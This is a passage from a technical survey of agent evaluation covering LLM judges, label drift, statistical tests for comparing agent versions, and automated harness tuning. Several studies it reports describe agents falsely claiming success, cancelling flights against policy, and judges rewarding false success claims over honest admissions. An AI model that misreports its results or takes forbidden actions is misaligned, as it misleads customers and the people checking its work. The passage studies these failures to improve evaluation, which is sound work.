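Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's two rates are the same on the labelled examples and on the outputs being scored. Li (2026) tested this assumption in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, using 35 public coding agents that share the same basic harness. LLM judges from several companies read the agents' patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with the benchmark's test results. The judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents, even for the same task. When Li corrected the scores of new agent versions with error rates measured on their predecessors, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A follow-up on the same tasks, with eight configurations of the OpenHands harness, also found more false acceptances for more capable agents.

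Part of this pattern may instead come from SWE-bench Verified's tests, which OpenAI's audit found reject some correct patches. More capable agents may write more of these patches, in which case some of the judges' apparent errors were correct verdicts. Li notes that independent human review of the patches is still pending. Most of the versions also differed in their underlying model, and nobody had tuned them against these judges. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge's old error rates don't carry over to a new agent, but it doesn't show how much tuning alone would change them.

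Fiedler found an extreme case, outside agent tasks, of a judge ranking two models in the wrong order. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. An estimator that used labelled answers from each model separately put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

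Separate human labels for each version solve the problem, but they remove much of the reason for using a judge. In Li's simulations of a comparison with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judges' verdicts to the labels narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%. When two versions are similar, most of the information for choosing between them comes from the human labels. The judge is more useful for sorting through transcripts and for criteria on which its measured errors are small.

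### How often judges pass failed trials

Im ran two agents on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench and graded the same 2,160 trials with the benchmark's database check and an LLM judge. When the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, graded the same trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of trials, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that failed the database check.

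To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 trials by hand. They weighted the results to represent the full set and found that the judge had wrongly passed 39.9% of all trials and wrongly failed 1.8%. About 43% of trials were failures by the human labels, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those failures. Its TPR was about 0.97 and its TNR about 0.08, which makes the denominator of the correction formula 0.05, too small for any realistic number of labels to make the judge's scores usable.

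The most serious failures in the hand-labelled sample were 11 trials in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, for example by cancelling a flight against the policy. The judge passed all 11, even after Im gave it the policy document. The strongest judge model Im tried passed six. With the policy document, that model caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct trials. A simple rule caught all 11 without a language model, by checking whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. The rule can't tell whether a permitted change has the right content, so it can only supplement the full database check.

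Better-equipped judges can be much more accurate. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning effort, running inside the coding agent Codex, to grade runs against rubrics for process and completion. On a sample of 50 tasks, the judge agreed with people on 96% of decisions. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.90. Small disagreements still affected the totals. On one strict measure of process, one run of the judge gave 26%, while people gave 20%. The model, rubrics and tasks all differ from Im's, so the two results don't show which difference matters most, but they do show that a team can't assume its judge has the same error rate as someone else's.

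A better prompt does not always make a judge model reliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models with various prompts on τ²-bench runs in which the agent claimed success, some truly and some falsely. It measured how often a judge ranked a true success above a false one, where guessing gives 0.50. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification with the correct answer. The judges also tended to rate agents that admitted failure below agents that falsely claimed success. If the payment service times out during Dana's refund, such a judge would prefer an agent that tells her the money is on its way. Tuning an agent against that judge would discourage the agent from admitting problems.

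### Rewriting the rubric from known failures

Quinn and colleagues tried to reduce such false passes by improving the rubric while leaving the judge model unchanged. Their method, RubricForge, starts with a generic rubric and a set of agent runs whose true results are known from the benchmark. The judge grades some of these runs. A language model then receives the runs the judge got wrong, with their true results, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible signs of success and failure. RubricForge tests each new rubric on separate validation runs, keeps the one whose grades best match the true results, and freezes it for the final test.

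Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, served as both agent and judge. On the final τ-bench set, the judge passed 9 of the 52 failed runs (17.3%) with the generic rubric and 6 (11.5%) with the new one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the number fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs. The overall gain in agreement on τ-bench was too small to rule out chance.

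The three runs that account for the τ-bench difference look like real improvements. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent reported a successful booking. The judge accepted that report under the generic rubric but failed the run under the new one. The requirement that the agent had fulfilled the request seemed to matter most, since removing it raised the false-pass rate to 13.5%. Adding four labelled examples to the generic rubric, a common and easier remedy, made the judge less accurate and led to 17 false passes.

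Both rubrics did worse on good runs, passing only 2 of 10. Quinn and colleagues consider this less important because a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. That may hold when a judge screens individual runs, but a team tuning an agent also acts on failures. If eight out of ten successes look like failures, developers will spend time fixing things that work. The RubricForge judge has a Youden's J of about 0.08, so its score is a poor guide to the true pass rate. The method could plausibly improve a rubric, but this test is too small, and its judge too weak, to show by how much.

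### Length, style and self-preference

Quinn and colleagues attribute many false passes to fluent, confident writing. Earlier research that Li cites found that judges favour longer answers and outputs from their own model, and that the order of two answers affects which one they choose. It is less clear how these biases apply to agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges treated long sequences of tool calls as evidence of completion, whether or not the calls had changed any data. But in the RubricForge test, neither rubric passed any of the 17 failed runs in the longest group. On airline tasks, the generic judge passed 3 of 8 failures by the wordier of two agents and 4 of 8 by the plainer one, which doesn't fit the fluency explanation.

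Li tested one part of that explanation by randomly varying whether judges of coding patches also saw the agent's closing message. Seeing the message didn't measurably increase how often they accepted incorrect patches. A patch gives judges something concrete to assess, so closing messages may influence them more in customer service, where much of the evidence is conversation.

None of these agent studies isolates self-preference. RubricForge used the same model as agent and judge, so any favouritism can't be separated from the model's other errors. A team comparing agents built on different models can at least repeat the grading with a judge from another company, as *SkillForgeBench* also does. If the ranking changes, the team needs human labels to decide which ranking to trust.

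### When reviewers change their standard

TPR and TNR measure agreement with human labels, but people may change their minds about what counts as a pass while labelling. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. In their tool, EvalGen, people grade a sample of outputs and the software selects the code checks or judge prompts that best match those grades. Users needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the outputs they had seen, so users couldn't have written them all in advance.

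In the refund shop, a reviewer might begin by passing every refusal that explains the 30-day rule. In transcript 21, the agent also tells the customer that the manufacturer's warranty may cover the repair. The reviewer decides that every refusal should mention this and fails transcript 22 for leaving it out. Her new standard may well be better, but the first 20 labels follow the old one. A judge that applies either standard consistently will appear to make mistakes, so she has to relabel the earlier transcripts.

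Drift can also distort a comparison between versions. If she labels the old agent's transcripts in March and the tuned agent's in April, she may hold the tuned agent to a stricter standard. She can avoid this by mixing the two sets and labeling them without knowing which version produced each transcript.

Written policies don't prevent the problem. Im's two annotators worked from the same airline and retail policies, yet they agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of trials. They then met and settled on a clearer criterion, which counted a trial as compliant if its final state was, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. After they relabelled the trials, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. From the start, they agreed in 84% of trials on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Policy compliance was also the only question on which no automated grader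 did better than always answering "compliant". Either poor graders or unreliable labels could explain that result.

Errors in the labels can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 770 of 1,000 trials are good and 230 are bad, and the reviewer mislabels 10% of each. She marks 284 trials as failures, but 77 of those are good. A perfect judge would pass these 77, so the team would measure its TNR as 207 out of 284, or 0.73. Its measured TPR would be 0.97. The refund team's judge has similar rates, so it might be nearly perfect, in which case correcting its scores would introduce an error.

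Human labels are still the best available reference for qualities that code can't check, provided the team measures how reliable they are. Two people can label the same sample independently, report how often they agree and discuss the differences. A fair recheck of the labels includes some transcripts on which the model judge and the human reviewer agreed. Rechecking only their disagreements tends to overstate the judge's accuracy, because mistakes that both made stay in the data.

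## How large a score difference has to be

Even with sound tasks and graders, a score depends partly on luck. Suppose the refund team has expanded its suite to 100 tasks, and version A of the agent passes 70 of them. The team rewrites a tool description and runs the new version, B, once on the same tasks. It passes 75. B may be better, but A might have passed 75 on another run, or the new description might happen to suit these particular tasks.

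In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran three models in two harnesses, at two temperature settings each, and repeated every combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one harness. Small differences in how the hardware rounds and batches calculations can change one word of the model's output, and that word influences everything the agent does next. In two runs of one task, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged slightly in phrasing. In one run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the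 task.

Longer tasks leave more room for scores to vary between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, three runs of the same model from the same starting state scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1.

### Succeeding once or every time

Two measures describe how an agent does over repeated trials. For a single task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability $p$,

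$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

If the agent has a 75% chance of success per trial, it succeeds at least once in three trials about 98% of the time, but in all three only about 42% of the time.

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers need to rely on. For example, pass@3 suits a coding tool that writes three patches and keeps one that passes the tests. pass@k is only appropriate if something can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. The refund agent can't issue three refunds and keep the best. If three customers report the same cracked kettle, pass^3 is the probability that all three are handled correctly.

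To estimate these measures for a suite, Bjarnason and colleagues run each task $m$ times and count its successes, $c$. They then average one of these two quantities over all the tasks:

$$1-\binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\ \text{ for pass@}k, \qquad \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\ \text{ for pass}^k.$$

If the agent solves a task in 7 of 10 trials, there are 35 ways to pick three successful trials and 120 ways to pick any three, so the estimate of pass^3 is 29%. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.7 gives 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

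Raising the whole suite's score to the power is a much bigger mistake. Devstral-2, one of the models tested, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every task had the same 63.5% chance of success, pass@5 would be 99% and pass^5 would be 10%. The agent actually solved about half of the tasks reliably and failed about a quarter nearly every time.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

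Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from an endless supply of similar tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate the agent would have on that whole supply. For a pass rate $\bar{s}$ on $n$ tasks, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}.$$

Version A's score of 70% has a standard error of 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from 61% to 79%. Version B's standard error is 4.3 points. If the team had tested the versions on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{4.6^2+4.3^2}$, or 6.3 points.

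Since both versions attempted the same tasks, the team can do better by comparing them task by task.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 63 | 7 |
| A fails | 12 | 18 |

The difference on a task is +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 otherwise. These differences vary less than the scores themselves, because a task that is easy or hard for both versions cancels out. The paired standard error is

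$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12+0.07-0.05^2}{100}} \approx 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points. The 95% interval for B's gain runs from −3.5 to 13.5 points, so the team hasn't established that B is better.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) estimated that, across 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size.

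McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the versions disagree. If A and B were equally good, each of the 19 disagreements would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur 36% of the time. To get below the customary 5%, B would have had to win 15 of the 19, for a lead of 11 points. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific instrument design, recommends reporting these counts and calculating the probability exactly, because the usual approximation is unreliable when disagreements are few. A small suite can be enough if one version wins every disagreement. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), two conditions differed on 6 of 43 tasks, and one condition won all six. The probability of this happening by chance is 3.1%, compared with 6.3% if there had been only five disagreements and one condition had won them all.

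### When the suite is small

Miller's intervals assume that the average score follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large suites. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised suites have too few tasks for this approximation. They simulated evals with known true pass rates and found that, with 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails if an agent passes every task. With 50 passes out of 50, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the agent can never fail.

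Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for small samples, or a Bayesian interval. The simplest Bayesian interval assumes that all pass rates are equally likely before the test and is computed from the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+\text{passes},\,1+\text{failures})$. For 50 out of 50, both methods give a lower limit of about 93%. For version A's 70 out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 78%, which is close to Miller's. The choice of method matters most for very small suites and for scores near 0% or 100%.

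A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that B is better than A. If we use only the 19 disagreements and treat every win rate as equally likely beforehand, that probability is 87%. That might be enough to choose between two prompts that cost the same, but the team would want stronger evidence before paying for a more expensive model. The 87% is valid only for a single planned comparison, because choosing the best of many versions inflates the winner's score.

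### More trials or more tasks

Running each task $K$ times reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller splits the variance of the average score into

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $x$ is the agent's true success rate on a task and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance between trials of task $i$. More trials shrink only the second term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 with one trial per task. Two trials per task then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. Running Dana's kettle task a hundred times tells the team nothing about a customer whose parcel never arrived.

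The same split determines how many tasks a paired comparison needs:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance across tasks of the difference in true success rates, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between trials for each version. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the first factor is about 7.85. With the variance in the refund example, detecting a 5-point gain would take about 590 tasks. The team can reliably detect a gain of about 12 points with its 100 tasks, and could detect one of about 17 points with its original 50. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest detectable gap on 198 questions is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

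Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks. Nine runs of each agent could show that B is better at those 500 software repairs, but whether that holds for repairs in general also depends on how well the tasks represent them.

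A team that runs several trials per task has to average them within each task before comparing versions. *AgentRewind* (2026) does this for 82 tasks, because counting every run as an independent result makes differences look significant too easily. Extra runs can still make real differences much easier to detect. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) added artificial 3-point effects to one agent's results. A test with six runs per version detected them every time, while a McNemar test with one run per version detected them 29.5% of the time. All the data came from the same twelve runs, so these rates are only illustrative.

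Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated trials. Miller warns that it can turn variation between trials into variation between tasks, which repeating trials can't reduce. It can also change the agent being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues found that in one harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

### Related tasks

If the refund team writes ten variants of the kettle complaint, an agent that misreads the damage policy may fail all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by first adding up, within each group, how far the scores lie above or below the suite's average:

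$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2},$$

where $D_c$ is that sum for group $c$. If related tasks tend to pass or fail together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. To compare two versions, the team applies the same idea to their differences on each task. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary one.

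*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how the number of sources affects the spread of scores by repeatedly drawing suites from larger collections. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 maths problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Software tasks from the same repository are less alike than variants of the same template, but 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much precision as 26 random ones.

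Clustered methods need enough groups to measure the variation between them. In Qiu's experiments with tasks from two repositories, 95% intervals from resampling whole repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time. A team with too few groups can instead use earlier results to estimate the similarity within groups. Results from ten earlier SWE-bench agents predicted the typical spread for other agents to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

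### Noise from the test infrastructure

None of these formulas accounts for differences in the machines that run the agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any container (the isolated environment for a trial) that exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 points.

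Giving the agent up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes from brief memory spikes, and the change in score was within the noise. Above three times, the extra resources let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. In a statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages and ran out of memory under tight limits. Others avoided the problem by writing the calculations themselves. In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are known to match.

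If version B always runs on the larger machine, extra trials only make the team more confident in the wrong explanation for the score difference. The team can alternate the two versions on the same machines, with the same memory and time limits, so that both run through the same slow periods. Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but they haven't measured this effect.

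State left over from earlier trials is another source of error, and Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing it in their checklist. If the database still contains Dana's refund from the previous trial, the agent may pass without doing anything, or refuse the request because she already has her money. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article by the evaluation software vendor Arize, also recommends recording timeouts and expired credentials separately from the agent's own mistakes.

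Leaving out trials spoiled by infrastructure failures can also bias the score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. The score on all 500 could differ by up to 4.6 percentage points. If the refund team has to drop tasks, it should drop the same ones for both versions.

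A defect in the evaluation harness can produce a large score difference that would pass any significance test. Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, described such a case in a talk that Arize reports. On an eval for a data-analysis agent, a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra compared the two models' transcripts side by side and noticed that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. The LIMIT clauses happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared after he repaired it. More trials would probably have reproduced the nine points, because the newer model did behave differently. The refund team could start by comparing transcripts from the 19 tasks on which A and B disagree.

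## How prompts, tools and harnesses are tuned against evals

Comparing versions A and B was one pass through a loop that a team repeats as long as it keeps tuning the agent:

1. Run the current agent on the suite to get a baseline score.
2. Read the transcripts of failed trials and look for a common cause.
3. Make one change that should remove the cause.
4. Run the changed agent on the same tasks.
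5. Keep the change if the results meet an acceptance rule. Otherwise, restore the previous version.
6. Return to step 2.

### Tuning by hand

Version A of the refund agent passes 70 of 100 tasks. Suppose a developer reads the 30 failed transcripts and finds that in 11 of them, the agent counted the 30-day period from the order date. She adds a sentence to the prompt saying that the period starts on delivery, and reruns the suite. Nine of the 11 tasks now pass. But three tasks that used to pass fail, because the agent now asks customers for the delivery date even when the order record contains it. The score rises to 76%. She can keep the sentence, drop it, or keep it and tell the agent where to find the date.

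In the notation used earlier, she is looking for the harness with the highest average score on a task set $D$ while the model $m$ stays fixed:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} R_x(\tau_x),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible harnesses. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HARNESSFLOW*, use this objective for an automated search and average each task's score over repeated trials. The suite score stands in for performance across all the shop's conversations, which nobody can measure.

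Developers can't test every prompt and program that would run, because each test takes a full run of the eval suite. They instead move from one working version to a slightly better one, a method known as hill climbing.

An engineer tuning an agent should make only one change at a time, as a search log published in *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows. In an automated search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first candidate removed stray markers from the terminal output and added a new prompt telling the agent to clean up after itself. The score fell from 64.4% to 58.9%. The second candidate kept the new prompt, repaired a different part of the code, and scored 57.8%. The language model running the search concluded that the prompt had lowered the scores by leading the agent to delete files it still needed. A third candidate with the original prompt scored 63.3%. The explanation is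 plausible, but these scores don't prove it because identical runs can differ by several points. Testing the first repair without the new prompt would have separated the two effects from the start.

### Better-Harness

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has automated the loop in a system called Better-Harness. Trivedy (2026), in *Better Harness*, describes six steps:

1. Developers collect tasks and tag each with the behaviour it tests, such as tool selection. They write some tasks by hand and take others from production transcripts and public datasets.
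2. They split each category into an optimisation set, whose results guide the changes, and a holdout set.
3. They run the unmodified agent on both sets.
4. An agent reads the scores and transcripts and makes one targeted change. This may involve a prompt and a tool together if they have to match.
5. The system checks whether the change solves new tasks without breaking others. If some tasks break, the agent learns which ones and tries to repair them in the next round.
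6. A person reviews the changes.

LangChain tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. Both models often stopped to ask about trivial details, so the loop added the instruction "Use reasonable defaults when the request clearly implies them." When users asked for a recurring report, the agents asked for a schedule the users had already given. The loop added "Do not ask for details the user already supplied," which would also help the refund agent that asks for a delivery date it already has. GLM-5 in particular kept repeating nearly identical searches before writing an email, so the loop added a third instruction to stop searching once it had enough material for a summary.

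LangChain also sells LangSmith, a product for recording and evaluating agent runs, so it benefits when teams build more evals. The experiment used a small sample of the company's own tasks in two categories, and Trivedy describes the effect of each instruction in words. The article is therefore more useful as a description of the method than as evidence of how much it helps.

### Evals as training data

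Trivedy calls evals the training data for the harness, and they carry similar risks. Tuning against a faulty task reinforces the wrong behavior, as happened with the blender refund in task 31. The harness can also fit the tasks used for tuning without improving on others, which is why Better-Harness has a holdout set. And if no task involves gift cards, tuning doesn't push the agent to handle them better.

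Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe *AutoSaddler*, another system for tuning harnesses. They compare harness tuning with neural network training step by step and find that harness tuning has no equivalent of the gradient. Calculus gives the direction in which to adjust each of a network's weights to reduce the error, but a failed refund doesn't show what to change in the harness. The cause could be the prompt, a tool's description, a bug in the tool, or the control code. AutoSaddler has to guess the cause, write a patch and rerun the same tasks to test the guess.

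The size of a change is also harder to control than in training, where the developer can make each step as small as they like. One new sentence in a prompt can alter every conversation. A refund team with 100 tasks also has far fewer examples than are normally used to train a network. Tuning can still work because the developer or language model proposing the edit already knows what a delivery date is and needs only a few failures to see the problem.

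People can read a prompt written in plain language, so a reviewer will notice if it mentions a detail from a test task, such as blenders. Lee, Nair and colleagues make the same point about code, where people can see a hard-coded answer that would be hidden in a model's weights.

### GEPA and the pool of prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the loop for prompts only. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, splits its tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and uses the validation set to choose among prompts. It keeps a pool of prompts that starts with only the original.

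In each round, GEPA takes a prompt from the pool and runs the system on a small batch of feedback tasks. A language model receives the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any text from the grader, such as an error message or a list of unmet criteria. It then writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and runs it on the whole validation set. When the budget of trials runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

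GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than the current best, because always revising the best one can use up the budget on an idea that has stopped improving. Suppose that, out of four validation tasks, prompt P passes tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt Q passes only task 4, and prompt R passes tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops R as a candidate for revision because P does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps Q, despite its low average, because Q passes a task that P fails. P leads on three tasks and Q on one, so GEPA picks P for revision 75% of the time and Q 25%. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

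GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser, reached 58.7%. The benchmarks cover question answering, mathematics and instruction following, so most of the tasks are much shorter than a refund conversation.

GEPA rewrote a prompt for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. The new prompt explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. For example, if the first result describes a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the system should search for the region. The new prompt also suggests a sample query about the population of Madeira, which is useful for far fewer questions.

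### Meta-Harness and the complete history

GEPA's language model revises a prompt after reading one batch of results. Lee, Nair and colleagues argue that revising a harness requires more evidence, because a decision about what to store in memory may cause a failure many steps later. Their system, Meta-Harness, saves the source code, scores and transcripts of every candidate harness in a folder. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, searches this folder with ordinary command-line tools and writes new harnesses as Python programs. In the search for a Terminal-Bench harness, the agent opened a median of 82 files per round, of which about two fifths were source code and another two fifths were transcripts.

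Meta-Harness tests every new harness that passes a basic interface check and saves even poor results, since a failed attempt may help to explain a later one. A typical search covers about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. It then returns a Pareto frontier, which is the set of harnesses that no other candidate beats on one measure without losing on another. The measures might be accuracy and the amount of text the model must process.

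Full transcripts helped the coding agent find a much better harness. On a text classification task, an agent that received only the earlier source code and scores found a harness with 41.3% accuracy on the tasks used for the search. Adding written summaries of the results didn't help, and the best harness scored 38.7%. With full transcripts, the best harness scored 56.7%.

On separate test data for the same task, the selected harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. In mathematics, Meta-Harness wrote a program that finds similar solved problems and shows them to the model. The program raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, although a standard keyword search raised it by 3.4.

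On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best harness found by the search scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that the search started from. The main change is that the new harness runs a command before the first model call to list the files, programming languages and package managers on the machine, and adds the result to the prompt. This saves the agent from spending its first two to four steps finding out what is installed.

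The 1.7-point gain is one or two tasks out of 89, so it could be chance. Meta-Harness also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. Lee, Nair and colleagues acknowledge this and say the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams tune on it too. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, which would catch the crudest kind of overfitting.

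### What a search costs

Testing even a few candidates takes many trials. Hong and colleagues tested only 15 candidates per benchmark, but they ran each one five times on about 100 validation tasks, for a total of roughly 7,500 trials per benchmark. Few product teams could run that many for every new model.

AutoSaddler is designed to use fewer trials. Like GEPA, it tests a patch on a small batch first and runs the validation set only if the patch helps. On GAIA2, a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, it reached 72.3% on the validation set after about 1,000 trials. GEPA and Meta-Harness levelled off at 64.6% and 61.5% after about 2,800 trials each. On separate test tasks, AutoSaddler scored 62.0%, GEPA 54.6%, Meta-Harness 53.2% and the original agent 53.0%.

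Park and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt both rival methods to the benchmark. A second AutoSaddler search scored 58.6% on the test tasks, so luck in the search can account for a few points. Meta-Harness did better when Hong and colleagues tested it on six other benchmarks, raising the average test score from 58.6% to 65.5%. Their own method, HarnessFlow, reached 69.5%. In both papers the developers' own method came first, so the rankings are less convincing than the evidence that automated search can improve a weak starting harness.

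### Which changes to accept

The acceptance rule can matter as much as the quality of the proposed changes. Suppose the refund team has four candidate changes to version A, which passes 70 of 100 tasks and costs $0.10 per conversation:

| Change | Newly passed | Newly failed | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that the 30 days run from delivery | 9 | 3 | $0.10 |
| Have a second model call check each decision | 12 | 1 | $0.24 |
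| Retry once after a payment timeout | 3 | 0 | $0.10 |
| Accept blender claims up to 45 days after delivery | 1 | 0 | $0.10 |

If only the average score counts, the second model call wins with 81%. If changes that cause any new task failures are rejected, only the retry and the blender exception remain. A cost limit of $0.15 excludes the second model call, the only change whose improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level (McNemar's test). The blender exception causes no new failures and stays within the cost limit, but it contradicts the shop's policy and gains its point only because task 31 is wrong.

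Average scores can hide serious regressions. An agent that passes nine more tasks may still be worse if it also refunds a customer whose identity it never verified. When AutoSaddler ran without validation checks or a review of what each patch had broken, it fixed about as many failed validation tasks as the full system but broke more of the tasks the agent had already solved. The resulting agent scored 50.6% on the GAIA2 test, below the original agent's 53.0%. In one round, AutoSaddler added a tool for sending progress messages and redirected the agent to it whenever the agent tried to send an ordinary message, and the share of previously solved validation tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%.

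*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by scoring each change on two sets of tasks. A model edits its own harness, and the system accepts an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises. The harnesses improved on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the pass rate on the second set rose from 40.5% to 61.9%. The paper calls the second set "held-out" because the model never receives its transcripts, but the system uses its scores to decide which edits to keep, so it is a validation set rather than an independent test.

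A useless change can also pass this rule by chance. Suppose a change has no effect, but ten tasks in each set happen to get a different result, each as likely to improve as to get worse. The score in a set then stays the same or rises 62% of the time, and the change meets the whole rule about 33% of the time. A stricter rule, that no solved task may ever fail, would instead reject harmless changes. If each of 70 solved tasks has a 97% chance of passing again, even an unchanged agent would break the rule 88% of the time. Better-Harness avoids this by accepting some regressions and watching a smaller group of tasks that should always pass.

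*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) instead requires sufficient evidence that a change improves performance on users' tasks before the old agent is replaced. This screens out more changes that scored higher by luck, but it also rejects many real improvements, because a suite of 100 tasks can reliably detect only gains of about 12 points or more.

A change can also help with one kind of task and harm another. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes graders. During its development, researchers and an automated loop tested changes over 32 rounds. Two of the changes each met the acceptance rule on only one benchmark and were adopted only there. The refund team could likewise include a new instruction in conversations about damaged goods and leave it out of those about lost parcels.

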